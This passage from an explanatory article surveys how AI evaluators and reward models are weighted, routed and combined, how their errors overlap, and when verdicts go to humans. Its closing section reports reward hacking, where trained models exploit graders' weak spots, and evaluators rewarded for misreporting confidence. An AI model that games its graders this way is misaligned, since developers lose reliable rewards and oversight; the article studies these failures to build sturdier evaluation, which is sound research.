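The largest gain, on the completeness of retrieval-based answers, is also the least trustworthy. Few human scores for completeness existed, so the researchers made their own labels by giving a full reference answer the top score and giving lower scores to versions with sentences deleted. The system's features include answer length, which strongly indicates how much is missing. The system could have learned to choose lenient evaluators for long answers and strict ones for short answers, which would raise the correlation even if none of the evaluators was good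 at detecting missing content. A model that predicted the score from the text features alone would have been a useful baseline.

The groundedness result for retrieval has that problem to a lesser degree, if at all. The best fixed panel, which used regression to find one set of weights for all ten evaluators, scored 0.65, and the system scored 0.68. Ignoring ties, this means the system put about 84% of pairs in the right order, compared with 82.5% for the panel. As in the inflation study, the fixed weights were already separate for each task, so the comparison tests only whether dividing a task further helps.

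Much of the improvement over the plain average came from leaving out weak evaluators. When the researchers varied panel size, an equal average of the best three to six evaluators scored 0.65, up from 0.58 for all ten. (In the main comparison, a similar panel whose size they had tuned on validation data scored only 0.59.) On the completeness of summaries, an equal average of the best four or five scored 0.48, slightly higher than the system scored at any size in the same test.

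Results on the individual data sets support this. The system's clearest win on groundedness was on CAQA, a set of questions generated from a knowledge graph, where it scored 0.68 and the regression panel scored 0.62. On each of the other two sets, a different single evaluator did about as well as the system. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.78 on HaluEval, compared with the system's 0.77, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.56 on RAGTruth, compared with the system's 0.57. A simple record of which evaluator did best on each data set would have captured most of the benefit on those two.

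There is good evidence that the system picked up real differences between evaluators. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the groundedness of short answers about as well as the other two evaluators that the researchers examined closely. It did much worse on long answers because it often gave full marks to unsupported content. In one case it passed an answer that linked the blue in Botswana's flag to the Okavango Delta, which the retrieved passages never mentioned. The system chose Gemini least often on long answers, which subject labels would not have separated from short ones.

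Still, the predictions were only moderately accurate. In the two tasks with published figures, the AUROC of the ten predictors ranged from 0.61 to 0.78. All ten evaluators also date from 2025 or earlier, and some were very weak. Gemma 3, for example, sometimes confused the summary with the source text. A panel of current models would make fewer such errors for a predictor to avoid.

### Does it work on unfamiliar material?

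Li and colleagues tested whether the patterns carry over to new data sets. They left out one data set at a time, trained the system on the others and tested it on the one left out. The table shows the results for the two tasks they tried.

| Held-out data | Jury-on-Demand | Fixed panel | Best single evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval relevance: ALCE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Retrieval relevance: HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
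| Retrieval relevance: MS MARCO | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Summary groundedness: DialSummEval | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Summary groundedness: SummEval | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Summary groundedness: TL;DR | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Summary groundedness: UniSumEval | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The system came first on six of the seven, a better result than local methods usually get on new material. The researchers say that only some of the learned patterns carried over. On SummEval, which consists of news summaries, the system did clearly worse than a fixed panel.

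Several of the system's leads over the best single evaluator are only 0.01 or 0.02, and the researchers report no margin of error for this test. On random splits of the same summary data, the system's scores had standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.08. The comparison also included only one fixed panel, so it doesn't show whether the system would beat well-chosen overall weights on new material. The held-out sets shared a task and a scoring scale with the training data, and a new kind of task would be harder.

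### Choosing a reward model for each prompt

Local records have a more practical use in choosing between reward models. Training a language model can require scores for hundreds of thousands of answers, and running several reward models on each answer takes a lot of computation. Some developers therefore try to pick the one best suited to each prompt, which is an extreme form of local weighting because the chosen model gets all the weight.

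*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), an early method, picks one of four reward models for each batch of prompts and needs no human labels. After each batch, it checks how easily the language model learned that reward model's preferences, and it favours reward models whose preferences were easy to learn on similar prompts. It also tries the others from time to time in case they have become more useful.

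*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) chooses a reward model separately for each pair of answers. Wu and Lu first train a small language model on 50,402 labelled pairs to predict which of four reward models will be right, given the prompt and both answers. The system then keeps adjusting those predictions during training.

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a third approach, in which an AI agent chooses a reward model without measured records. The agent reads descriptions of the available models and picks the one that seems to fit the query. If none fits, it can download another or write a program to check the answer, for example by running code against test cases.

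The table compares these methods with the best single reward model and a panel of all the reward models. The figures for Nguyen and colleagues are the trained language model's average accuracy on three reasoning tests. The other figures are the share of preferences that the chosen reward model got right, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Trial | Choice by prompt | Best single reward model | Panel | Labels used to learn the choice |
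|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, main method | 76.32 | 74.87 | 73.65 | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues, trained classifier | 74.60 | 74.87 | 73.65 | Pairs from RewardBench |
| Wu and Lu, familiar data | 90.31 | 81.43 | 83.17 | 50,402 pairs |
| Wu and Lu, new data | 87.92 | 87.65 | 85.64 | 50,402 pairs |
| Feng and colleagues | 90.44 | 87.19 | 87.44 | None |

The second row shows no benefit from local records. The classifier learned from labelled examples which reward model suited which query, but the language model trained with it did slightly worse than one trained with the best single reward model. Picking a reward model at random for each batch scored 74.74%, so the classifier's choices were no better than random. The labelled examples came from RewardBench and the training prompts came from other sources, which may explain why the classifier didn't help.

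The same problem is easier to see in the next two rows. On pairs from one of the collections used to train it, the predictor beat the best single reward model by 8.9 points. On RewardBench 2, which was new to it, the lead fell to 0.27 points, or 8 pairs out of 2,939. (All these accuracies look better than they should, because the researchers left out pairs that every reward model got wrong.)

A much simpler method, choosing a reward model by subject, could have done better on the new data. The smallest of the four reward models, with 0.6 billion parameters, got 90.05% of the maths pairs right, while the predictor's choices got 86.83%. Using that model for maths and the best overall one for everything else would have given 88.8% across all subjects, and using the best model in each of the five subjects would have given 89.6%. Those choices rely on knowing the results, so the figures overstate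 what a tester could achieve. But the small model's lead on maths is large enough that a modest number of labelled maths pairs would have revealed it, which makes them more useful here than the 50,402 labels from other collections.

The evidence for choosing by training loss is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues found a gain of 1.45 points over the best single reward model, and of 0.9 over a panel method that kept only the preferences on which the reward models agreed most. When Wu and Lu tested the method with different reward models, it labelled 85.54% of the RewardBench 2 pairs correctly, compared with 87.65% for the best single reward model. One possible reason is that training loss doesn't measure whether a preference is correct. Preferences from a reward model that shares the language model's mistakes would also be easy to learn.

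In Wu and Lu's work, adjusting the choice during training raised accuracy on the new pairs slightly, from 87.92% to 88.23%. In their main experiment, a language model trained with the full method solved 75.66% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 74.53% for one trained with the best single reward model. The difference, about 15 of 1,319 problems, is within sampling error.

The 3.25-point gain in the last row of the table is the most encouraging, because the agent had no labelled examples to learn from. The agent runs by default on GPT-5, which may already contain a good deal of information about which reward models suit which tasks. The agent's success suggests that descriptions of reward models could be a starting point where nobody has measured the models' local performance, although the descriptions are only as reliable as the developers who wrote them.

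Categories may also be too coarse in some cases. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) deals with choosing a model to answer each prompt. Predicting each model's reward from the prompt itself worked better than choosing the model with the best average in the prompt's category. Success was measured by a reward model's score, which the predictor had been trained to predict, so the result doesn't show that people would have preferred the answers.

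### Are the gains worth the labels and the computing?

Labels are easy to get for multiple-choice questions because the answers are already known. In the MMLU-Pro trial, local weights performed best with just fifty seed questions per subject, and a tester could collect that many for most school and university subjects. Human scores are harder to collect. To study the groundedness of retrieval-based answers, Li and colleagues used three data sets with about 9,200 labelled answers in total, and all ten evaluators had to score the ones used for training. The resulting correlation was 0.03 higher than with fixed regression weights. Those also need labels, but far fewer, because there are only ten weights to estimate.

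Once trained, a system that chooses evaluators in advance can use less computation than a full panel. Jury-on-Demand typically needed three of its ten evaluators to judge groundedness, though it needed seven to judge the completeness of summaries. Choosing one reward model at a time saves more. Nguyen and colleagues' method took half the training time of averaging all four reward models' scores. Feng and colleagues report that their method used about 80% fewer tokens and 75% less GPU time than having GPT-5 grade every answer. Choosing evaluators this way can therefore be worthwhile even where it adds little accuracy, if the alternative is running the whole panel. It saves no computation compared with always using the best single evaluator.

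Someone who knows the question type can also change the evaluator's instructions instead of the panel's weights. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tested this on 1,753 items from RewardBench 2 by adding a one-sentence criterion suited to each item's category to the evaluator's prompt. Combined with averaging repeated scores from the same model, this raised accuracy by 13.5 points to 85.8%, at 1.3 times the original cost. Sending items to different models according to how much repeated scores varied also helped, but gave less improvement for the money.

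Most of the 13.5 points may come from the repeated scoring. With a smaller model and eight scores per item, the extra sentence raised accuracy from 79.2% to 81.5%. That is still a good improvement for one sentence, and it requires no record of any evaluator's past performance. The criteria matched the benchmark's own categories, so the benefit could be smaller where the types of question are less clear. Anyone testing local weights should first give every evaluator the best available instructions for each type of question, because some of the differences in their local records may then disappear.

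## What if all the evaluators fail on the same questions?

Weighting the evaluators' votes can only settle disagreements between them. If an answer deserves a pass and every evaluator fails it, no set of positive weights can produce the right verdict, because there are no votes for a pass to weight. Negative weights help only on types of question where an evaluator is usually wrong.

Language models often fail on the same questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 of MMLU-Pro's more than 12,000 questions, although faulty reference answers may account for some of these. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the best single model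 was right on only 90.5% and a majority vote on 84.3%.

The models therefore rarely all failed on the same legal question. Most of the panel's mistakes happened because models that were wrong together outvoted others that were right. Weighting the models' votes better could correct some of those mistakes, but not all, because with 15 models, one will often pick the right option by luck.

### How many independent votes does a panel contain?

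The effective number of votes measures how much the overlap costs. Record each evaluator's result on a question as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let r be the average correlation between two evaluators' results. If every evaluator's results have the same variance σ², the average over k evaluators has variance

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

The average over n independent evaluators would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

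n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.39, nine evaluators are equivalent to n = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Five are equivalent to just under two, and adding more evaluators could never raise n above 1/r, or about 2.6.

The value of 0.39 comes from a real panel of nine models from seven developers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked them whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The main test used 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset, and the reference label was the most common answer among 100 people. Kohli also tested the panel on two similar datasets and on RewardBench. The formula describes averages, not majority votes, so Kohli separately simulated how accurate a majority vote would be if the same evaluators erred independently.

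| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote | Accuracy weights | Best single evaluator | Majority vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single evaluator beat the panel on three datasets and was two questions behind it on MNLI. Weighting each vote by the evaluator's accuracy made almost no difference.

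Agreement was also much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be if the evaluators made errors independently. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. With independent errors, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

Choosing models from different developers didn't solve the problem. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. The effective number of votes fell to 1.93 when Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, and to 1.94 when the models were asked to reason step by step. Stronger models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

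Different kinds of evaluators can also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 most confident errors of a decision model called Jev, 12 from each of seven collections, and compared them with three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's mistake, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors were independent. A majority vote of the three models could have avoided at most five of the 84 errors, because only 10 verdicts differed from Jev's and each correction needs two.

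Some of these shared errors may come from disputable labels. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. But ambiguity can't explain all of the shared errors, because Kohli's panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 MNLI pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

### What does this imply for local weights?

Kohli gave each evaluator one accuracy weight per dataset. The evaluators' accuracy on MNLI ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%, so weights proportional to accuracy were nearly equal. The result shows that such weights add little on a panel of similar evaluators with overlapping errors, but it leaves open whether some evaluators were better on recognisable types of sentence.

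Local weights had some room to help. The majority was wrong on 280 MNLI pairs. All nine evaluators were wrong on 51 of them, and at least one was right on the other 229. Many of those right answers must have been luck, since there were only three possible answers. To recover the rest, a tester would have to predict from the sentences which evaluator to believe.

The results across datasets better support keeping a separate record for each dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 68.3% of the MNLI pairs, less often than Qwen3-32B, but it was the best evaluator on SNLI, where it beat the panel by 6.5 points. A tester with separate records could have followed Qwen on MNLI and Claude on SNLI. Correlated errors reduce the benefit of combining votes, but they don't prevent a tester from choosing the best evaluator for each type of question.

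Shared errors can even make local records more valuable. In the earlier example, evaluator C was best at code, while D and E were better at essays. Suppose D and E always give the same verdict. With the original overall weights, they outvote C on every question, and the panel's accuracy falls from 81.2% to 70%. If the pair counted as a single vote under overall weights, C would decide every question and accuracy would rise to 75%. With local weights that also counted the pair once, C would decide the code questions and the pair would decide the essays, raising accuracy to 85%.

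The overlap also changes how much to trust the panel. When D and E agree against C on an essay, they are right 91% of the time if they are independent, but 73% of the time if E copies D. The verdict is the same in both cases, but in the second case it needs a human check.

### Can a panel allow for shared errors?

Many methods for combining votes don't allow for shared failures. The Dawid–Skene method (1979) estimates the evaluators' error rates without any reference labels. It starts with guesses at the correct answers, such as the majority verdicts, and uses them to estimate how often each evaluator makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

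The method assumes that evaluators err independently once the correct answer is fixed. If several share a mistake, it can treat their agreement as evidence that they are reliable and give them more weight. Kohli found that the method scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly below a plain majority vote, and 89.5% on AlphaNLI, slightly above a majority vote.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of evaluators. If v_j is 1 when evaluator j votes for a pass and 0 otherwise, the log odds that a pass is correct are

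b₀ + Σ a_j v_j + Σ b_jk v_j v_k.

The first sum is a weighted vote. The second adjusts the total when two particular evaluators both vote for a pass, so a pair that often passes bad answers together can count for less than their two weights added together. If the evaluators influence each other's votes equally strongly whichever answer is correct, the second sum disappears, and the best rule is a weighted vote whose weights account for the overlap.

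In principle, the pattern of votes can reveal a mistake that most of the panel shares. Suppose bad answers produce mixed votes that lean towards a fail, while good answers produce near-unanimous votes, usually for a pass but sometimes for a fail. A near-unanimous fail is then evidence that the answer is good. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that, in such a case, a rule that assumes evaluators vote independently keeps misjudging a fixed share of answers no matter how many evaluators are added, while the best rule approaches perfect accuracy. The case is artificial, and a tester would need good evidence of such a pattern before overruling a nearly unanimous panel.

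The results on real data are promising. With six language models as evaluators and no labels for fitting, the pairwise method scored 90% on judging whether passages were relevant, compared with 82% for a weighted vote, 79% against 72% on toxic comments, and 68% against 61% on summaries. The main comparison leaves out the best single evaluator, which was the hardest baseline to beat in Kohli's tests.

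Kohli's attempt to use correlations was less successful. Adjusting each evaluator's weight for overlap with the others recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to shared errors on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI. Estimating dependence also takes a lot of data. Nine evaluators form 36 pairs, and a local version would have to estimate all 36 relationships for each type of question. Balasubramanian and colleagues used 1,000 to 3,000 items per task for their main results, although those items didn't need labels.

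### Which questions should go to a human?

When no weighting is good enough, a local record can still show that a type of question should go to people. The earlier rule for human checks assumed that the human was always right. More realistically, suppose the panel is wrong on a share e of questions and the human on a share h. If the human's verdict replaces the panel's, each check prevents e − h mistakes on average. When a check costs $1 and a mistake costs $10, the check is worth paying for only if the human's error rate is more than 10 points lower than the panel's. If the panel is wrong on 25% of contracts, they should go to a lawyer who is wrong on 5%, but not to someone who is wrong on 20%.

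Trust in a panel of evaluators should depend on the panel's own accuracy record. Estimating that accuracy from each evaluator's separate record requires an assumption about how their errors overlap. Comparing the panel's final verdicts with reference labels avoids that assumption because it counts shared errors too. The labelled sample must be random so that it includes unanimous verdicts.

Sending whole types to humans can be wasteful if the panel does well on some questions within a type. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to accept only the more confident verdicts while limiting the error rate among them:

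1. People label a random sample of questions, and the evaluator gives a verdict and a confidence score for each.
2. The tester starts with a very high confidence threshold and counts the errors among the verdicts above it.
3. From that count, the tester calculates an upper limit on the true error rate, allowing for bad luck in the sample.
4. The tester lowers the threshold step by step, and stops before the upper limit exceeds the target.

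Suppose a tester wants an error rate of at most 10% and accepts a 10% risk of missing that target. If a confidence threshold admits the 200 most confident verdicts and 12 are wrong, the measured error rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold passes. If a lower threshold admits 300 verdicts and 25 are wrong, the measured rate is 8.3%, but the threshold fails because the upper limit is about 11%. The tester therefore keeps the higher threshold and sends everything below it elsewhere.

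Jung and colleagues sent uncertain verdicts from cheap models to stronger ones, and set aside whatever the strongest was also unsure about. On summaries, with 500 labels and a target of 90% agreement with people, the system accepted verdicts on 55.7% of the questions and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When they used GPT-4 alone and chose a threshold from the measured error rate without allowing for chance, they met the target only 47.5% of the time. The models are now obsolete, but the guarantee doesn't depend on how good the evaluator is. The system accepts fewer verdicts from an evaluator that is weak or often confidently wrong.

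The guarantee requires the labelled sample to represent the questions the system will be used on. It can fail if the mix of questions changes or if a developer trains a model to exploit the evaluators' shared weaknesses. The method passed one test of a modest change, in which the answers in the sample came from different AI models than the answers to the later questions.

The limit also applies to all accepted verdicts together. If 80% of them concern code and are wrong 3% of the time, and 20% concern essays and are wrong 30% of the time, the overall error rate is 8.4%, which meets the 10% target despite the poor results on essays. A separate threshold for each type would fix this, but it would require more labels. For a 10% target and a 10% risk of missing it, each type needs at least 22 labelled verdicts above the threshold, even if none is wrong. If the evaluators are confidently wrong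 too often for any threshold to meet the target, humans judge all questions of that type.

### Can a panel's risk be ranked without labels?

Labels are expensive, so Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tried to identify risky verdicts from the panel's behaviour alone. Their method, SCUR, first fits a statistical model of how each evaluator responds to the panel's shared preferences. It then measures three things about each question:

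- how undecided the panel is, according to the model;
- how uncertain the individual evaluators are, and how far their probabilities differ from what the rest of the panel would predict;
- how much the evaluators' probabilities depend on the order of the answers or the wording of the marking instructions.

SCUR converts each measurement into a percentile among unlabelled questions, with higher percentiles meaning more risk. If the percentiles, written as fractions, are z₁, z₂ and z₃, the score is

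1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3).

The score gives one strong warning more weight than an average would. For example, percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.71, while their average is 0.63. In one case from Chatbot Arena, every evaluator preferred the answer that people had rejected. SCUR gave their verdict a score of 0.97 because the evaluators' probabilities changed so much when the answers swapped places.

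The table shows how often the majority verdict was wrong, both across all the test questions and on the half that SCUR ranked safest. The last column shows the best result from four simpler measures, such as how evenly the votes were split.

| Benchmark | All questions | Safest half by SCUR | Safest half by the best simpler measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
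| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

On MMLU, the panel was wrong on 6.2% of the safest half and therefore on about 40% of the other half, which makes the ranking very useful for deciding what people should check. Most of the improvement was also available from simpler measures. (MMLU and HaluEval had no results with changed order or instructions, so SCUR used only two of its three measurements there.)

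SCUR's ranking doesn't show how many verdicts are safe to accept. With a 10% limit on errors, someone could accept the safest-ranked half on MMLU but not on Chatbot Arena, and they would need labels to find that out. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, particularly when evaluators share systematic errors. SCUR can't detect an error if all the evaluators are confidently wrong whatever the order and instructions. But it ranked errors better than the simpler measures even when at least 80% of the evaluators agreed, so it can detect some shared errors. It would be sensible to rank verdicts with SCUR and set the threshold by applying Jung and colleagues' procedure to a labelled sample, since that procedure can work with any reasonable measure of confidence.

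### Do people do better where AI evaluators fail?

Sending a question to a human is only useful if the human is more likely than the AI evaluators to get it right, and people often struggle with the same questions. When Jung and colleagues had several people judge the same chat answers, an average of 90% sided with the majority on the questions the researchers' system accepted, but only 82% on those it set aside.

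In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that people could still help when an AI fact-checker was unsure. They compared the AI with online participants on 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of the participants was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the participants were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, though the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same data, which slightly inflates the result.

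By the cost rule above, the people's 10.8-point lead would barely justify the checks, even if the five or six ratings per sentence cost only $1 in total. The case for checking was much stronger when participants could see the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected. Their majority vote was then right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

A broader test found much less benefit. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared GPT-5-mini with members of the public on questions about factual knowledge, long texts, reasoning and deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the 952 test questions, and a majority vote of the participants was right on 49.9%. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9%. Using confidence to choose between them raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, too little to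 distinguish from chance.

Sorting the questions by dataset wouldn't have helped much either. People did better than the AI on only one of the eight datasets, a test of detecting deception called Hidden Agenda, and they led by a single question out of 60 (83.3% to 81.7%). The differences within datasets were more useful. On Hidden Agenda, people were better at noticing social manipulation, while the AI was better at detecting technical threats. A local record would have to separate those cases to exploit the difference. The AI's confidence couldn't separate them, because on the deception tests it predicted whether the AI was right no better than chance.

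These results probably understate what specialists could add. Few members of the public can answer graduate-level science questions, and a tester would normally send a contract to a lawyer. But newer models will have overtaken people on some of the questions GPT-5-mini got wrong.

People can also end up repeating the AI's mistakes. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, then researched them online. Afterward, they were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Jain and colleagues found a similar problem when they showed participants the AI's reasoning and verdict. This helped when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, participants were less accurate than they were without assistance.

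It is therefore safer to get a human verdict before revealing the panel's. Showing people the evidence without the verdict can help, but perhaps not for long. After more practice, Jain and colleagues' participants raised their individual accuracy without assistance from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall on the difficult sentences. Human evaluators' local records can go out of date too, so a tester who sends them whole types of question should keep measuring how well they do.

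## Can weights based on local records be gamed?

An evaluator's past record is a good guide only if nobody has adapted to it. That assumption becomes risky once verdicts decide which answers earn a reward and records decide which evaluators people use. The model under evaluation may learn to produce the kind of answer that the most heavily weighted evaluator misjudges. An evaluator may earn its weight on easy questions and then fail on important ones. The rule that sets the weights may also reward evaluators for misstating their confidence. All of this can happen without anyone planning it, because training and selection favour whatever scores well.

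### Answers that drift towards an evaluator's weak spots

Geoffrey Irving described the underlying problem in a post for the UK's AI Security Institute about debate, in which two AI systems argue over a question and humans settle the small points that decide the argument. Suppose the humans are wrong on only 2% of the questions that people normally ask. Trained debaters influence which questions reach the humans, and they might end up asking almost nothing outside that 2%. A low error rate on natural questions therefore gives no assurance about the questions that a trained system produces. Irving adds that testers can always identify those questions by watching the trained debaters.

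The same reasoning applies to an AI evaluator that supplies the reward in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an evaluator's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Training can raise the score by increasing either true quality or bias. Reward hacking occurs when bias keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

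In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed this in medicine and science. They trained a small language model on rewards from an AI grader, which checked each answer against a list of criteria. Three frontier models not used in the training graded the same answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the model's newly credited criteria all three frontier models rejected.

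| Grader used in training | Subject | Credits wrongly given before training (share of all criteria) | Rejected share of new credits during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

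The last two columns measure different things, so the jump from 10.3% to 39% isn't itself a sign of hacking. The rise from 39% to 65% is better evidence, although some of it could happen without hacking. Once a model meets most of the criteria it can really meet, the grader's chance mistakes make up more of the new credits. But on HealthBench, used as an outside check, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

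Even when a model was trained with a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, judges that saw the criteria preferred its answers, while judges that didn't see them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. No weighting can correct this if every evaluator applies the same incomplete criteria.

A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can still be easy to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model against seven AI judges of maths answers. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but it exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one run of three. The log-odds formula would give the first judge a weight of 3.84 and the second 2.63, so it would favour the one that was easier to exploit.

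Exploitation depended on how often the model already produced a kind of bad answer and how often the judge accepted it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied these two rates before training. In all 12 of the main runs with exploitation, the model first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The researchers had planted these bad answers in the model beforehand, and when they didn't, they saw no exploitation within 300 training steps. The result is therefore better evidence about which weakness a model will find than about how often models find one. It also suggests that local records would be more useful if they tested each evaluator on bad answers that the model in question actually produces.

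### Records built on easy questions

Suppose an evaluator gets 48 of 50 seed questions right. The log-odds formula gives it a weight of ln(48/2), or 3.18. Three evaluators that are each right 70% of the time have a combined weight of 2.54, so the first evaluator outvotes them even when they all disagree with it. If the seed questions were easy and the evaluator is right on only 55% of the important questions, the panel will also be right on 55% of them. A majority vote of the other three would have been right on 78%, assuming independent errors.

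Shrinkage protects against this only temporarily, because it corrects for luck, and the evaluator's record on easy questions isn't due to luck. Suppose the tester shrinks the record towards an overall accuracy of 85%, counting that figure as 40 questions' worth of evidence. The evaluator's weight falls to 2.33, and the other three can outvote it when they agree. But once its record reaches 480 right out of 500 easy questions, its weight rises again to 2.98.

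Online marketplaces have the same problem, which researchers call value imbalance. A seller can earn a good reputation on cheap goods and then cheat on expensive ones. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) simulated such sellers under five published reputation systems. Under four of them, the cheats earned between 26% and 125% more than honest sellers. One of the four, the Beta Reputation System, counts honest and dishonest sales regardless of their value, much as the beta-binomial formula counts right and wrong verdicts. The cheats earned only 35% as much as honest sellers under the fifth system, which makes sellers stake trust points in proportion to the value of each sale.

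*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2006), a study of 819 eBay sellers, provides some evidence of similar behaviour in real markets. Among sellers who stopped selling, negative ratings made up 4.38% of their last 25 ratings, compared with 1.61% over their whole histories. One seller with 22,755 positive ratings received 11 negative ones in the last 25 sales. Some of these sellers may have been struggling rather than exploiting their reputations. The study also found that a typical seller started out as a buyer, so part of the seller's early record came from paying for goods, which is weak evidence of honesty in selling them.

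*ReputationPro* (2013) treats value imbalance as one case of a broader problem, in which a trader earns trust in one context and uses it in another. It proposes making trust depend on the upcoming transaction. This supports using local records for AI evaluators, provided the question types separate easy questions from important ones. Good verdicts on routine code would then earn an evaluator no weight on security reviews. But if both belong to a single type called "code", an evaluator can still earn trust on routine code and use it on security reviews, and it needs fewer easy questions to do so than it would with an overall record.

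A tester can also count each seed question in proportion to its importance, as the fifth marketplace system does. Suppose 10 of the 50 questions were important and the evaluator's only two mistakes were on those. If each important question counts ten times, the evaluator's weight falls from 3.18 to ln(120/20), or 1.79, and the other three evaluators can outvote it. However, the record becomes noisier because most of the estimate now depends on ten questions.

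### Rewards for misreporting

Some scoring rules give an evaluator more weight for stating a probability it doesn't believe. Suppose the tester uses absolute error, the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. An evaluator that believes there is a 60% chance that the answer is correct, but reports p, has an expected error of

0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.6 − 0.2p.

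If an evaluator believes an answer is 60% likely to be correct and is scored by absolute error, reporting 60% gives an expected error of 0.48, while reporting 100% gives 0.40, the lowest possible. With squared error, the expected value for a report of p is 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p², which is lowest when p is 60%. A scoring rule is called proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score. Squared error and the log score are both proper.

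*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies forecasters who want as much weight as possible. In one example, one forecaster believes an event has a 49% chance and another is certain it will happen. If weights depend on absolute error, the first reports 0% and the second 100%. Their beliefs average nearly 75%, but their reports average 50%.

Using a proper rule to set the weights restores honesty, but it weakens the worst-case guarantee if the user cares about absolute error. With honest forecasters, a standard algorithm that always backs the side with more weight has, in the long run, at most twice the total error of the best forecaster. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that no algorithm of this kind that keeps selfish forecasters honest can match that guarantee. The best one they found guarantees at most 2 + √2, or about 3.4, times the best forecaster's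 error. For algorithms that choose at random in proportion to the weights, the guarantee worsens from 1 to 2.62 times. These are worst cases, and in simulations the algorithms that keep forecasters honest did much better than the standard one did with selfish forecasters.

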